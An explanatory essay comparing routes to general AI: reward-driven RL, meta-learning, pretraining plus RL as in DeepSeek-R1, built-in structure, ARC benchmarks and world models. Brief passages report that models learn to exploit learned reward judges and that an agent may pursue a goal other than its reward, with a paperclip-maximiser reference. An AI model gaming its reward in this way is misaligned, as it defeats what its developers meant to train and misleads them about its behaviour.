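A simple version shows how an agent can learn a step size. Let $g_{t,i}$ be the derivative of the agent's error at time $t$ with respect to weight $w_i$. The agent updates the weight by

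$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i\, g_{t,i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the step size. When the next observation arrives, the agent has a new error $L_{t+1}$, and

$$\frac{\partial L_{t+1}}{\partial \alpha_i} = -\, g_{t+1,i}\; g_{t,i}$$

If both derivatives have the same sign, a larger step would have made the new error smaller, so $\alpha_i$ should rise. If the signs differ, the agent overshot and $\alpha_i$ should fall. Sutton calls this process online cross-validation because the agent uses each new observation to test the previous update before learning from that observation. Weights that track something changeable can keep large steps, while weights that hold settled knowledge get small ones. This should reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

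OaK's learned predictions come from a cycle the agent repeats throughout its life. It builds new features from existing ones, ranks them by usefulness, and sets itself a subproblem for each of the best. In a maze, a useful feature might be whether the agent is in a doorway, and the subproblem would be to reach a doorway. Solving it gives the agent an option. The agent then learns to predict where that option leads and how much reward it collects on the way, so it can plan from doorway to doorway instead of step by step. The agent can use those plans and predictions to find further features.

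This is meta-learning without a separate training phase. The RL² agent's outer loop needed 1,000 sample mazes before the agent could learn a new one quickly. OaK would run both loops at once on whatever experience it has, so nobody would have to assemble a task distribution, though it would learn little from monotonous experience. OaK is still an outline. Sutton estimates that some steps seem done and others await reliable continual deep learning, while for the rest he has many ideas but no specific proposal. Silver also worked on the learned update rule of Oh and colleagues, which replaces more of the hand-written algorithm than OaK's step sizes do.

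Architecture search has a smaller role partly because Silver and Sutton believe that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a powerful enough foundation. An OaK agent would also build much of its own structure as it learned. Architecture search usually compares networks after training, so it is not obvious when to compare agents that never finish training. Sutton told AIhub that AI's big controversies, such as neural networks versus symbolic rules, are about how to compute, while researchers neglect what to compute and why.

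Someone still has to find an architecture that can learn continually. Dwarkesh Patel, summing up Sutton's case in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, says that language models can't learn on the job and that fixing this will require "some new architecture". Sutton is designing one by hand. By the reasoning of *The Bitter Lesson*, a large enough automatic search should eventually design a better one, and the case for reward doesn't rule this out.

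### Can one number express every goal?

All these proposals use a scalar reward, a single number at each step. Vamplew and colleagues accept that maximising it could produce learning, knowledge and imitation, but doubt that it could account for abilities that involve conflicting objectives, as when a speaker wants to persuade someone without losing their trust.

The usual way to combine objectives is a weighted sum, which can exclude good compromises whatever the weights. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans. Plan A scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, plan B scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and plan C scores 4 for each. With weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on care, A gets $10w$, B gets $10(1-w)$ and C always gets 4. Either A or B always gets at least 5, so the robot never chooses C, even if its owner would reject any plan that scores 0 for speed or care.

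That rules out weighted sums, but a scalar reward can take other forms. If the owner rewards the robot with the lower of its two scores, C earns 4 and the others earn nothing. A strict priority is harder to express, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. No fixed weighting can do this if any gain in safety, however small, must outweigh any gain in speed. If there are only finitely many policies, a large enough weight on safety would give the right order, but the designer would have to know how large.

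Vamplew and colleagues also point to animals. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours, and its brain values food more when it is hungry. Fixed weights on each drive can't reproduce this, but a scalar reward that depends on how hungry the animal is could. Evolution optimised for reproductive fitness alone and produced animals with many drives. Vamplew and colleagues grant that an artificial agent might likewise develop internal objectives from a single reward, but argue that designing several objectives directly is more practical. That is sensible engineering advice, but a weaker claim than the one in their title, that scalar reward is not enough.

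Their better argument is that an agent that receives separate scores for speed and care can learn about both and adapt almost at once if its owner starts to value care more, while an agent that receives only the total has to learn again. Sutton remains unconvinced. He told AIhub that people who want both a fancy car and a nice home are choosing between strategies for getting one reward, and that a single number will remain his "null hypothesis" for as long as he can hold on to it.

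### A task that no Markov reward captures

Most RL algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues considered three ways to specify a task and proved that each can specify some tasks that no Markov reward captures.

A small case shows why. An agent moves back and forth between two rooms, whatever it does, and presses the left or right button in each. Its task is to press the same button in both rooms, and either button will do. Let $r_1(x)$ and $r_2(y)$ be the rewards for pressing button $x$ in the first room and $y$ in the second. An agent that starts in the first room and always makes the same choices has the discounted return

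$$V(x,y) = \frac{r_1(x) + \gamma\, r_2(y)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Write L for left and R for right. Whatever the four rewards are,

$$V(L,L) + V(R,R) = V(L,R) + V(R,L)$$

because each side contains every reward exactly once. For the rewards to express the task, both matching policies would have to beat both mismatched ones. The left side would then be larger than the right, which is impossible.

The obvious fix is to include the last button pressed in the state. The designer can then give +1 for pressing it again, and both matching policies earn the most reward. Silver and Sutton's proposed reward network could do this, since its input is the agent's interactions with the user and the world. Another fix, from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), is to pick one acceptable policy and give +1 for each action that follows it and −1 for any other. That works for any policy that always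 takes the same action in the same state. But if the chosen policy presses left in both rooms, this reward would punish the agent for pressing right in both, even though that is acceptable too. The designer also needs to know the correct action in every state, which leaves the agent little to discover.

Memory may not solve every problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for expressing multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that construct a suitable Markov reward when one exists. These algorithms need a full description of the environment, which a designer has for a two-room environment but not for the natural world.

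Michael Bowling and colleagues tackled the broader reward hypothesis, Sutton's claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) they neither confirm nor refute it, but set out what has to be true of a goal for the claim to hold. The goal must be a preference over outcomes that obeys the four axioms of expected utility theory:

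- Any two outcomes are comparable.
- Preferences don't run in circles.
- Mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change which is better.
- No outcome matters so much that a small enough chance of it can't be traded against something else.

A further axiom governs how preferences carry over time. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* similarly concludes that, unless an extra axiom it proposes holds, an agent may need a second signal alongside the reward, a multiplier that changes how much later rewards count.

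*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals that a person can't compare or can't measure on a common scale. For example, giving safety strict priority violates the fourth axiom, and being unable to rank a good family life against a good career violates the first. Sutton answers that people make such trade-offs all the time. They do, but being forced to choose doesn't prove that they had a common scale beforehand.

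These results weaken the reward hypothesis more than they weaken "Reward is enough". The reward hypothesis holds that reward can express every goal, so a single counterexample refutes it. "Reward is enough" requires only that some reward would produce intelligence. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could become extremely intelligent even if no scalar reward could express its owner's goals. The theorems matter more for directing such an agent towards chosen goals than for whether one is possible.

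### Finding the reward and learning from it

Even if a suitable reward exists, people have to find it and an agent has to learn from it in a reasonable time. Sutton acknowledges this gap. Asked why the 2021 paper didn't explain how an agent should build models of the world, he said reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution".

Vamplew and colleagues note that describing a squirrel as maximising survival doesn't explain how to build a reward that would make a machine behave like one. A simple reward, such as one for collecting pebbles, avoids that difficulty but gives the agent an absurd goal, which they compare to the thought experiment of a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips. Silver and Sutton reply that user feedback could correct a bad reward before it did much harm, but admit that nothing guarantees this. Even with a well-chosen reward, an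 agent can learn a goal other than the one the reward describes.

Learning time is the larger obstacle to the claim about intelligence. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, each from four options. Acting at random, it would need about $4^{20}$ attempts, or 1.1 trillion, to get its first reward, and before then it has nothing to learn from. AlphaGo's successors avoided this by playing against themselves. Every game of Go has a winner, so even a beginner gets wins to learn from. The programs used these results to learn a value function, which predicts the final result from the current position and so gives useful feedback on every move. Most goals in life don't involve an equally weak opponent, so an agent can't get early rewards this way.

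According to the lecture on "Reward is enough", the natural world is rich enough to require general intelligence, but most environments in RL research aren't. The natural world is slow, though. Silver and Sutton observe that a new drug still needs trials, which can't be completed overnight, and suggest that such delays may limit how fast AI improves itself. A simulator can run millions of times faster, but someone has to build it, and it contains only what they put in.

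Silver and Sutton acknowledge that human data gave agents a head start that reduced the need for exploration. This weakens the case for reward as the main ingredient of learning in practice, and favours the approach AI companies now use, which is to pretrain on human text and then apply RL. Silver and Sutton predict only that agents will learn "predominantly" from experience, which allows for such a head start.

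### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton now each have a company. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence, based in London. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes it as an "anti-LLM" developer that wants to build RL "superlearners", and reports that in June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) puts its valuation at $5 billion and says it intends to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. One of the six is Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on the learned update rule. *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) points out that all six joined after the company was founded. Oh's arrival suggests that the company may let machines discover some of its learning algorithms,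 which would bring it closer to Clune's plan than the 2021 paper was.

Sutton left the game programmer John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, and founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs fundamentally new ideas. He and Silver took a much more favorable view of the available tools a year earlier. Sutton is more optimistic about fixing forgetting, which he calls "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Oak Lab aims to build, within five to ten years, a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

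Sutton and Javed call synthetic data, which the AI industry uses to make up for the shortage of human data, "a big mistake". They base this on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every model of it is an approximation that needs constant updating. Data generated by a model contains that model's errors and no new observations to correct them. Silver and Sutton had already argued in 2025 that an improving agent would soon have nothing left to learn from a fixed procedure for generating data.

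The objection can't apply to everything a machine generates. The proofs AlphaProof generated were useful because a proof checker tested them. OaK itself would plan with imagined experience from a learned model, though new observations would keep correcting that model. Synthetic data seems to escape Sutton's criticism if it passes a check by something outside the model. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy disagrees with Sutton more broadly. In The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’*, he likens language models to ghosts distilled from human writing, unlike animals, which develop through experience, and considers improving these models a legitimate path.

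The big world hypothesis also poses a problem for Silver if his company trains agents mainly in simulators, as DeepMind did for games. The agents would gather experience quickly in a simulator, but by Sutton's argument they would eventually learn everything in it and still be unprepared for the world outside.

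## The rival cases: scaling pretrained models, and building in structure

Clune wants algorithms to find the parts of an AI system, and Silver and Sutton want an agent to learn nearly everything from reward. Two other groups favor other approaches. Supporters of scaling think a large network trained on broad data already learns how to learn, so it needs no separate meta-learning stage or architecture search. Supporters of built-in structure think neither search nor reward will get far unless people first give the learner the right assumptions about the world.

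### How predicting text can teach a network to learn

A language model trains by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of documents. Training changes its weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\right]$$

where $d$ is a document from the collection and $x_t$ is its $t$-th token. Nothing in the formula mentions learning to learn. But each document poses a small learning problem, because its early tokens contain information that helps to predict the later ones.

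Suppose half the documents list numbers with their doubles and the other half list numbers with their squares. A list that opens with 2 and 4 fits both rules. If the next number is 3, the network can do no better than give 6 and 9 equal probability, which costs it one bit. After it has seen the 9, it can predict that 25 will follow 5 at no cost. A network that ignored the earlier entries would keep paying one bit for each new pair, so training favours weights that work out the rule from the entries so far. In general, the ideal prediction is

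$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_{\le t})\; p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, z)$$

where $z$ stands for the hidden facts behind the document, such as its rule, its language or its author's purpose. The estimate of $z$ improves with every token while the weights stay fixed, which is in-context learning.

RL² and language-model pretraining both have an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop is two episodes in one maze for RL² and reading one document for pretraining, and the outer loop adjusts the weights over many such tasks. OpenAI's researchers described their language model GPT-3 in these terms in 2020. The big difference is the variety of tasks. Duan and colleagues trained RL² on 1,000 mazes of a single kind, whereas the internet contains translations, exam answers, debugging sessions and legal arguments, which nobody had to label as tasks. Pretraining therefore has a much richer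 task distribution than any set of mazes, which is an advantage if variety makes a learned learner general.

The argument has a gap, though, because the second formula describes a perfect predictor, which a real network may only approximate. A network could also store the common rules in its weights and use the context only to choose among them, so in the example it would never have to learn a new rule. Only controlled experiments can show how far in-context learners go beyond choosing among stored rules.

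### Adding RL: DeepSeek-R1

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which doesn't by itself train it to solve problems. RL adds that goal. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the clearest public account of this stage. The Chinese company applied RL directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on examples of worked reasoning, and called the result R1-Zero.

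DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering. A program then rewarded correct answers, or code that passed a set of tests, and gave equal weight to correct formatting of the reasoning and answer. It didn't score the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks as judges at this stage because a model tends to learn to exploit their errors during long training.

For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm, called GRPO, compared them with one another. Answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, got the advantage

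$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

GRPO raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. It limits how much one update can change the model and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from that question.

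Pretraining therefore eases the exploration problem, which weakens the case for reward because an agent acting at random may never earn its first reward. A model that answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

That 15.6% was the starting score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students. After 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero scored 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Combining 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives.

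R1-Zero was much less useful outside problems with checkable answers. It mixed English and Chinese, and it performed poorly at writing and open-ended questions. To make R1, the model it released for general use, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning and alternated RL with training on good answers. It also brought back neural reward models, training one to score helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared, and one to score safety on 106,000 labelled answers. The last RL stage used preference rewards only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them. These learned scores differ from the rewards in Silver and Sutton's plan, which come from the consequences of an action.

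### Does RL add abilities or bring them out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RL of this kind teaches a model anything new. They compared pretrained "base" models with RL-trained versions by a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, its expected score over $N$ problems is

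$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^k\right]$$

With $k=1$ this is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$ it shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

The RL-trained models did better at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at $k=128$. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, so its average accuracy is 6%. RL raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy rises to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model will solve only the first.

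Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest questions that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions from a set of school mathematics problems. Its answers to hard competition problems were often long and included self-checking, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to RL. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes good reasoning more likely but does not create new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new kinds.

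One objection is that they tested short training runs. A coding model in their comparison had trained for 832 steps, while R1-Zero had trained for 10,400. In a 2025 project called ProRL, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It solved some problems that the starting model had failed at every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, using a curriculum of training problems.

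Both sides could be right, given how GRPO computes its updates. It learns nothing from a question when every sampled answer fails, so a short run mostly strengthens what already works. In a longer run, success on moderately hard problems may lead to occasional success on harder ones, making those useful for training too. Yue and colleagues had themselves called for more RL and for tasks with many rounds of interaction.

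RL can also add something new even when the base model could have produced the same solution. On long tasks, making each step reliable is in practice a new ability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and RL raises the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 90%. The base model could already produce every step, but its chance of finishing the task was $0.1^{20}$, or one in $10^{20}$, so no feasible number of attempts would have found the solution. The trained model's chance is about 12%.

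AlphaProof goes further by continuing to train while it works on a problem. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system generates millions of variants of the most difficult problems and learns from them by RL. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. It needed several days of computation, but solving problems this way is hard to describe as merely bringing out answers the network already had.

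### How far the recipe had gone by late 2026

AI companies disclose less about their newest models than DeepSeek did about R1, but they too pretrain on broad data and then apply RL. The results now go far beyond school competitions. Faisal (2026) recounts in *ARC Prize 2026* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture.

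None of these proofs was in the training data, because nobody had found them. That answers part of Silver and Sutton's claim that human data limits what a system can discover. It doesn't show how much pretraining and RL each contributed, and advocates of both can reasonably claim some of the credit.

Supporters of combining the methods reply that the successful recipe is already a combination. They argue that pretraining is implicit meta-learning and the next stage is RL, so the recipe already uses two of the three methods and leaves only the architecture for people to design. Much of this is true. In-context learning is a learning algorithm that emerged from training without anyone writing it, as Clune predicted for his second pillar.

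But people still supply more than the architecture. DeepSeek's researchers wrote the GRPO update, the reward rules and the schedule of training stages, and chose the questions. The text also came from people, so Clune's third pillar, generated environments, plays little part in R1. A supporter of scaling can accept that meta-learning happens, but claim that it is a by-product of learning to predict and that money for a separate outer loop would be better spent on extra pretraining or RL. Calling the recipe a hybrid doesn't refute this claim, but a learned update rule or a searched architecture that beat the standard one at equal cost would.

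Many supporters of scaling also cite "The Bitter Lesson", although Sutton himself doubts that language models are the way forward.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

The case for built-in structure often starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in the 1990s and then, with William Macready, for search. Suppose a learner must find a rule that gives yes or no for every combination of three switches. There are 8 combinations, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The learner sees the right answer for 5 combinations, which leaves 8 rules that fit. For each combination it hasn't seen, four of those rules give yes and four give no. Whatever it predicts for the remaining three, it gets 1.5 right on average across the 8 rules, the same as tossing a coin.

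The general theorem has the same form. Every learning algorithm does equally well on unseen cases when its results are averaged equally over all possible rules. Similarly, every search method that avoids repeats does as well as random search, averaged equally over all possible scoring functions. A learner can beat chance only if its assumptions suit its world. If so, a completely general learner is impossible, and it would make sense for people to build in the assumptions they know to be good.

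The weak point is that the average counts all possible rules equally, and almost all of them have no pattern. With 20 switches there are about a million combinations and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ rules, but fewer than $2^{1001}$ of these have a description of 1,000 bits or less. The natural world seems to follow rules with short descriptions much more often than an equal draw would allow, or science wouldn't work. The very broad assumption that simpler rules are more likely could then be enough to learn a great deal.

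The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions, but not how many, or that people have to supply them. Evolution supplied ours, and a meta-learner can get its assumptions from its training tasks. But the theorem also applies to meta-learners. If every pairing of training tasks with later tasks were equally likely, learning the training tasks wouldn't help with the later ones. Meta-learning therefore works only to the extent that later tasks resemble the training tasks, and how closely they do is an empirical question.

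### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the software library Keras, thinks that AI research has been measuring the wrong thing. A system can become very skilled at chess by playing enough games, or because a programmer wrote the skill in, and neither shows that it could learn something else. In 2019 he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills. Without some of its weighting terms, his measure is

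$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the system's experience. Priors are the knowledge it starts with. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the one with less prior knowledge and less practice is more intelligent.

Chollet's measure doesn't require built-in structure, since more priors lower the score. But a fair comparison with people requires giving the machine similar priors, which he takes from psychologists' work on "core knowledge" of objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. The puzzles in his ARC benchmark require little knowledge beyond these priors. Each shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the change and apply it to a new grid. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's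 fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, he presented ARC as an antidote to the deep learning paradigm.

For several years ARC was good evidence for his side. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, while the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. The winner of the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. The best public model, GPT-6.2, scores 95.8%, according to the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

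The methods used on ARC-AGI-2 allow a rough comparison of the rival views. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a solver with no neural network. It uses evolutionary search, guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge, to look for the shortest program that explains each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks for about $0.000035 each. Combined with the best neural system of 2025, it reached 31.53%, more than either alone. A small neural network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started with a pretrained language model and reached 87.22%.

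These systems use different amounts of computing power and weren't all scored on the same tasks, so the exact gaps between their scores mean little. Still, it is fairly clear that built-in structure helps a lot when computing power is scarce, and that pretraining helps far more once there is enough computing power to do it.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a harder test, a set of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model that controls what the model can keep from one move to the next. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other kind, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories.

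| Model, late 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard-harness scores come from Faisal, and the best scores come from ARC Prize's leaderboard. People designed the adapters, so a supporter of structure could cite the gaps between the columns, but an adapter adds only memory, with no knowledge of the games. Similarly, Frieder's agent learned each game only through its context and its own files of confirmed and rejected rules, without training any weights on the test games, and scored 75.56%.

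Chollet's measure is about efficiency, so the number of moves also matters. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider adapter, this predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

That is strong evidence against the idea that pretrained models can't learn new things efficiently. A defender of Chollet's measure can answer that moves in the game are only part of the experience that the formula counts. The model had also read more text than a person could in thousands of lifetimes. But people also bring a childhood and an evolutionary history to the game. Nobody has a good way to put these on the same scale as text, so the full measure can't be used to tell which player is more intelligent.

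ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize's next benchmark, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

### LeCun's case for world models

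Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants a different kind of structure, in which people decide how the machine's parts fit together but the machine learns its knowledge of the world. His 2022 position paper describes six modules, including a perception system, a world model that predicts the results of actions, and a cost module that scores those results.

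LeCun's main complaint about RL is that the agent learns little from each experience. A reward is a single number that may arrive only at the end of an episode, whereas every moment of a video can be used to check a detailed prediction. He once compared intelligence to a cake in which learning without labels is the sponge, learning from labelled examples is the icing and RL is the cherry. A person learning to drive doesn't need to go over a cliff to learn to avoid it, because she can foresee the result.

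In his design, an encoder turns each observation into a summary $s_t$. A predictor $P$ takes the summary and an action $a_t$, and training reduces its error on the next summary:

$$\left\| P(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \right\|^2$$

The model predicts summaries instead of pixels because much of what a camera records, such as the movement of leaves, is unpredictable and unimportant. An encoder that gave every observation the same summary would reduce the prediction error to zero without capturing any information, so training also has to keep the summaries informative. To act, the agent tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. RL would have a minor role, mainly to correct the world model or the cost module when a plan turns out badly.

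One of LeCun's two well-known arguments against relying on language models concerns data. By his estimate, a child's eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second. Over the 16,000 waking hours of the first four years, that comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. The comparison makes text look like a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, but visual input is very repetitive, so those bytes may contain much less useful information than their number suggests.

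The other argument, that errors accumulate, has held up poorly. It assumes that each token has an independent chance $e$ of putting the answer irretrievably wrong, so an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability $(1-e)^n$. With $e$ at 0.1% and $n$ at 10,000, that is about 1 in 20,000. But R1-Zero's accuracy rose as its answers grew longer, partly because it learned to detect mistakes and backtrack, which means those mistakes were neither independent nor irretrievable.

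Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 also counts against the need for a separate world-model module. It wrote down the mechanics of each unfamiliar game as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. When it could run code, it built simulators and planners, then checked their predictions against what happened. It made world models as it needed them, although its network had no module designed for them. But the games are simple grids with no randomness, and LeCun is concerned with messy, continuous experience such as handling objects, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

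LeCun and Sutton are closer than their slogans suggest. Sutton's OaK and LeCun's agent both plan with a learned model and act to improve a score. They differ over whether reward or prediction should drive most of the learning. The success of pretraining followed by RL fits the proportions in LeCun's cake analogy quite well, although the pretraining uses text, the material he trusts least.

### Routes that may compound

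In all these positions, the approaches compete for attention and money. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for Google's new DeepMind Institute, Genewein (2026) instead sets out four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence and expects them to compound. The routes are scaling up models and data, shifts to new technical paradigms, better coordination among many agents, and recursive self-improvement. For instance, a larger model might discover a better architecture, which would make the next round of scaling cheaper.

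The essay is about what follows human-level AI, so it doesn't settle which route leads there. Compounding also isn't guaranteed, because progress on one route may take resources from the others if they all need the same scarce chips or slow experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), the longer report on the same four routes, leaves open whether such frictions will be negligible or substantial.

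Much of the disagreement between the camps comes down to questions that experiments can answer.

| Question | A yes would favour | A no would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Do systems that have learned to learn cope with tasks unlike those they trained on? | Meta-learning, whether explicit or through pretraining | Built-in structure, or agents that never stop updating their weights |
| Can a search find learning algorithms that beat those people write, at equal cost? | Clune's AI-GAs | Scaling with hand-written algorithms |
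| Can a search find an architecture clearly better than the transformer? | Clune's AI-GAs | Scaling a fixed design |
| Does long RL training give a model abilities that pretraining did not? | Silver and Sutton's emphasis on experience | Spending more on pretraining |
| Can machines generate enough useful training tasks without drawing on human data? | AI-GAs and RL in simulators | Pretraining on human data, or learning in the natural world |
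| Does combining the methods achieve more than spending the same computing power on one? | AI-GAs and the compounding view | Scaling the current recipe |

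## Do agents trained to learn cope with unfamiliar tasks?

An agent that adapts quickly only to tasks similar to those it was trained on may be useful, but it isn't a route to general intelligence. The case for meta-learning therefore depends on how far beyond its training tasks an agent can still learn quickly. Researchers have tested this in settings ranging from slot-machine problems to language-model agents. Slot-machine problems are the best starting point because they are simple enough for researchers to work out exactly what an agent should learn and where it should fail.

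### A learning algorithm inside a network's memory

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) appeared in the same month as RL². It introduced nearly the same method and tested it mostly on bandit problems. A bandit is a set of slot-machine arms, each with its own hidden probability of paying out. The player must divide a fixed number of pulls between finding the best arm and profiting from it.

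As in RL², the network received its previous action and reward at each step and started each task with an empty memory, but each task was a single episode. It trained on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each. Wang and colleagues then froze its weights and tested it on new bandits, so any improvement over the 100 pulls was in-context learning. When they removed the reward from the inputs, performance fell to chance.

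When the arms' reward probabilities were unrelated, the network beat two standard hand-written algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but did worse than the Gittins index, which is optimal for such problems. The learned approach was more useful when the bandits had a structure that the standard algorithms ignore. In one experiment with 11 arms and five pulls, one arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave a small reward that revealed which arm gave 5. Pulling that last arm first earns 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for any other arm. Without being programmed to do so, the network learned to give up immediate reward for this information. It pulled the last arm first, then collected 5 on every remaining pull.

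### A bandit worked by hand

Suppose one arm pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the better arm is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A player pulls the left arm and wins. By Bayes' rule, the probability that left is the better arm is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

A second pull on the left will win with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, against 0.18 for the right. If the first pull had lost, these probabilities would be swapped.

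Later pulls work in the same way. A win on the left or a loss on the right multiplies the odds that left is better by 9, while a loss on the left or a win on the right divides them by 9. The player therefore has to remember only one number, $d$, which is how many more results have favoured left than right:

$$P(\text{left is better}) = \frac{9^d}{1 + 9^d}$$

Both arms give equally strong evidence, so there is no reason to sacrifice reward for information. The best strategy is to pull left when $d$ is positive, right when it is negative, and either arm when it is zero. A network trained on many of these bandits should end up storing something equivalent to $d$.

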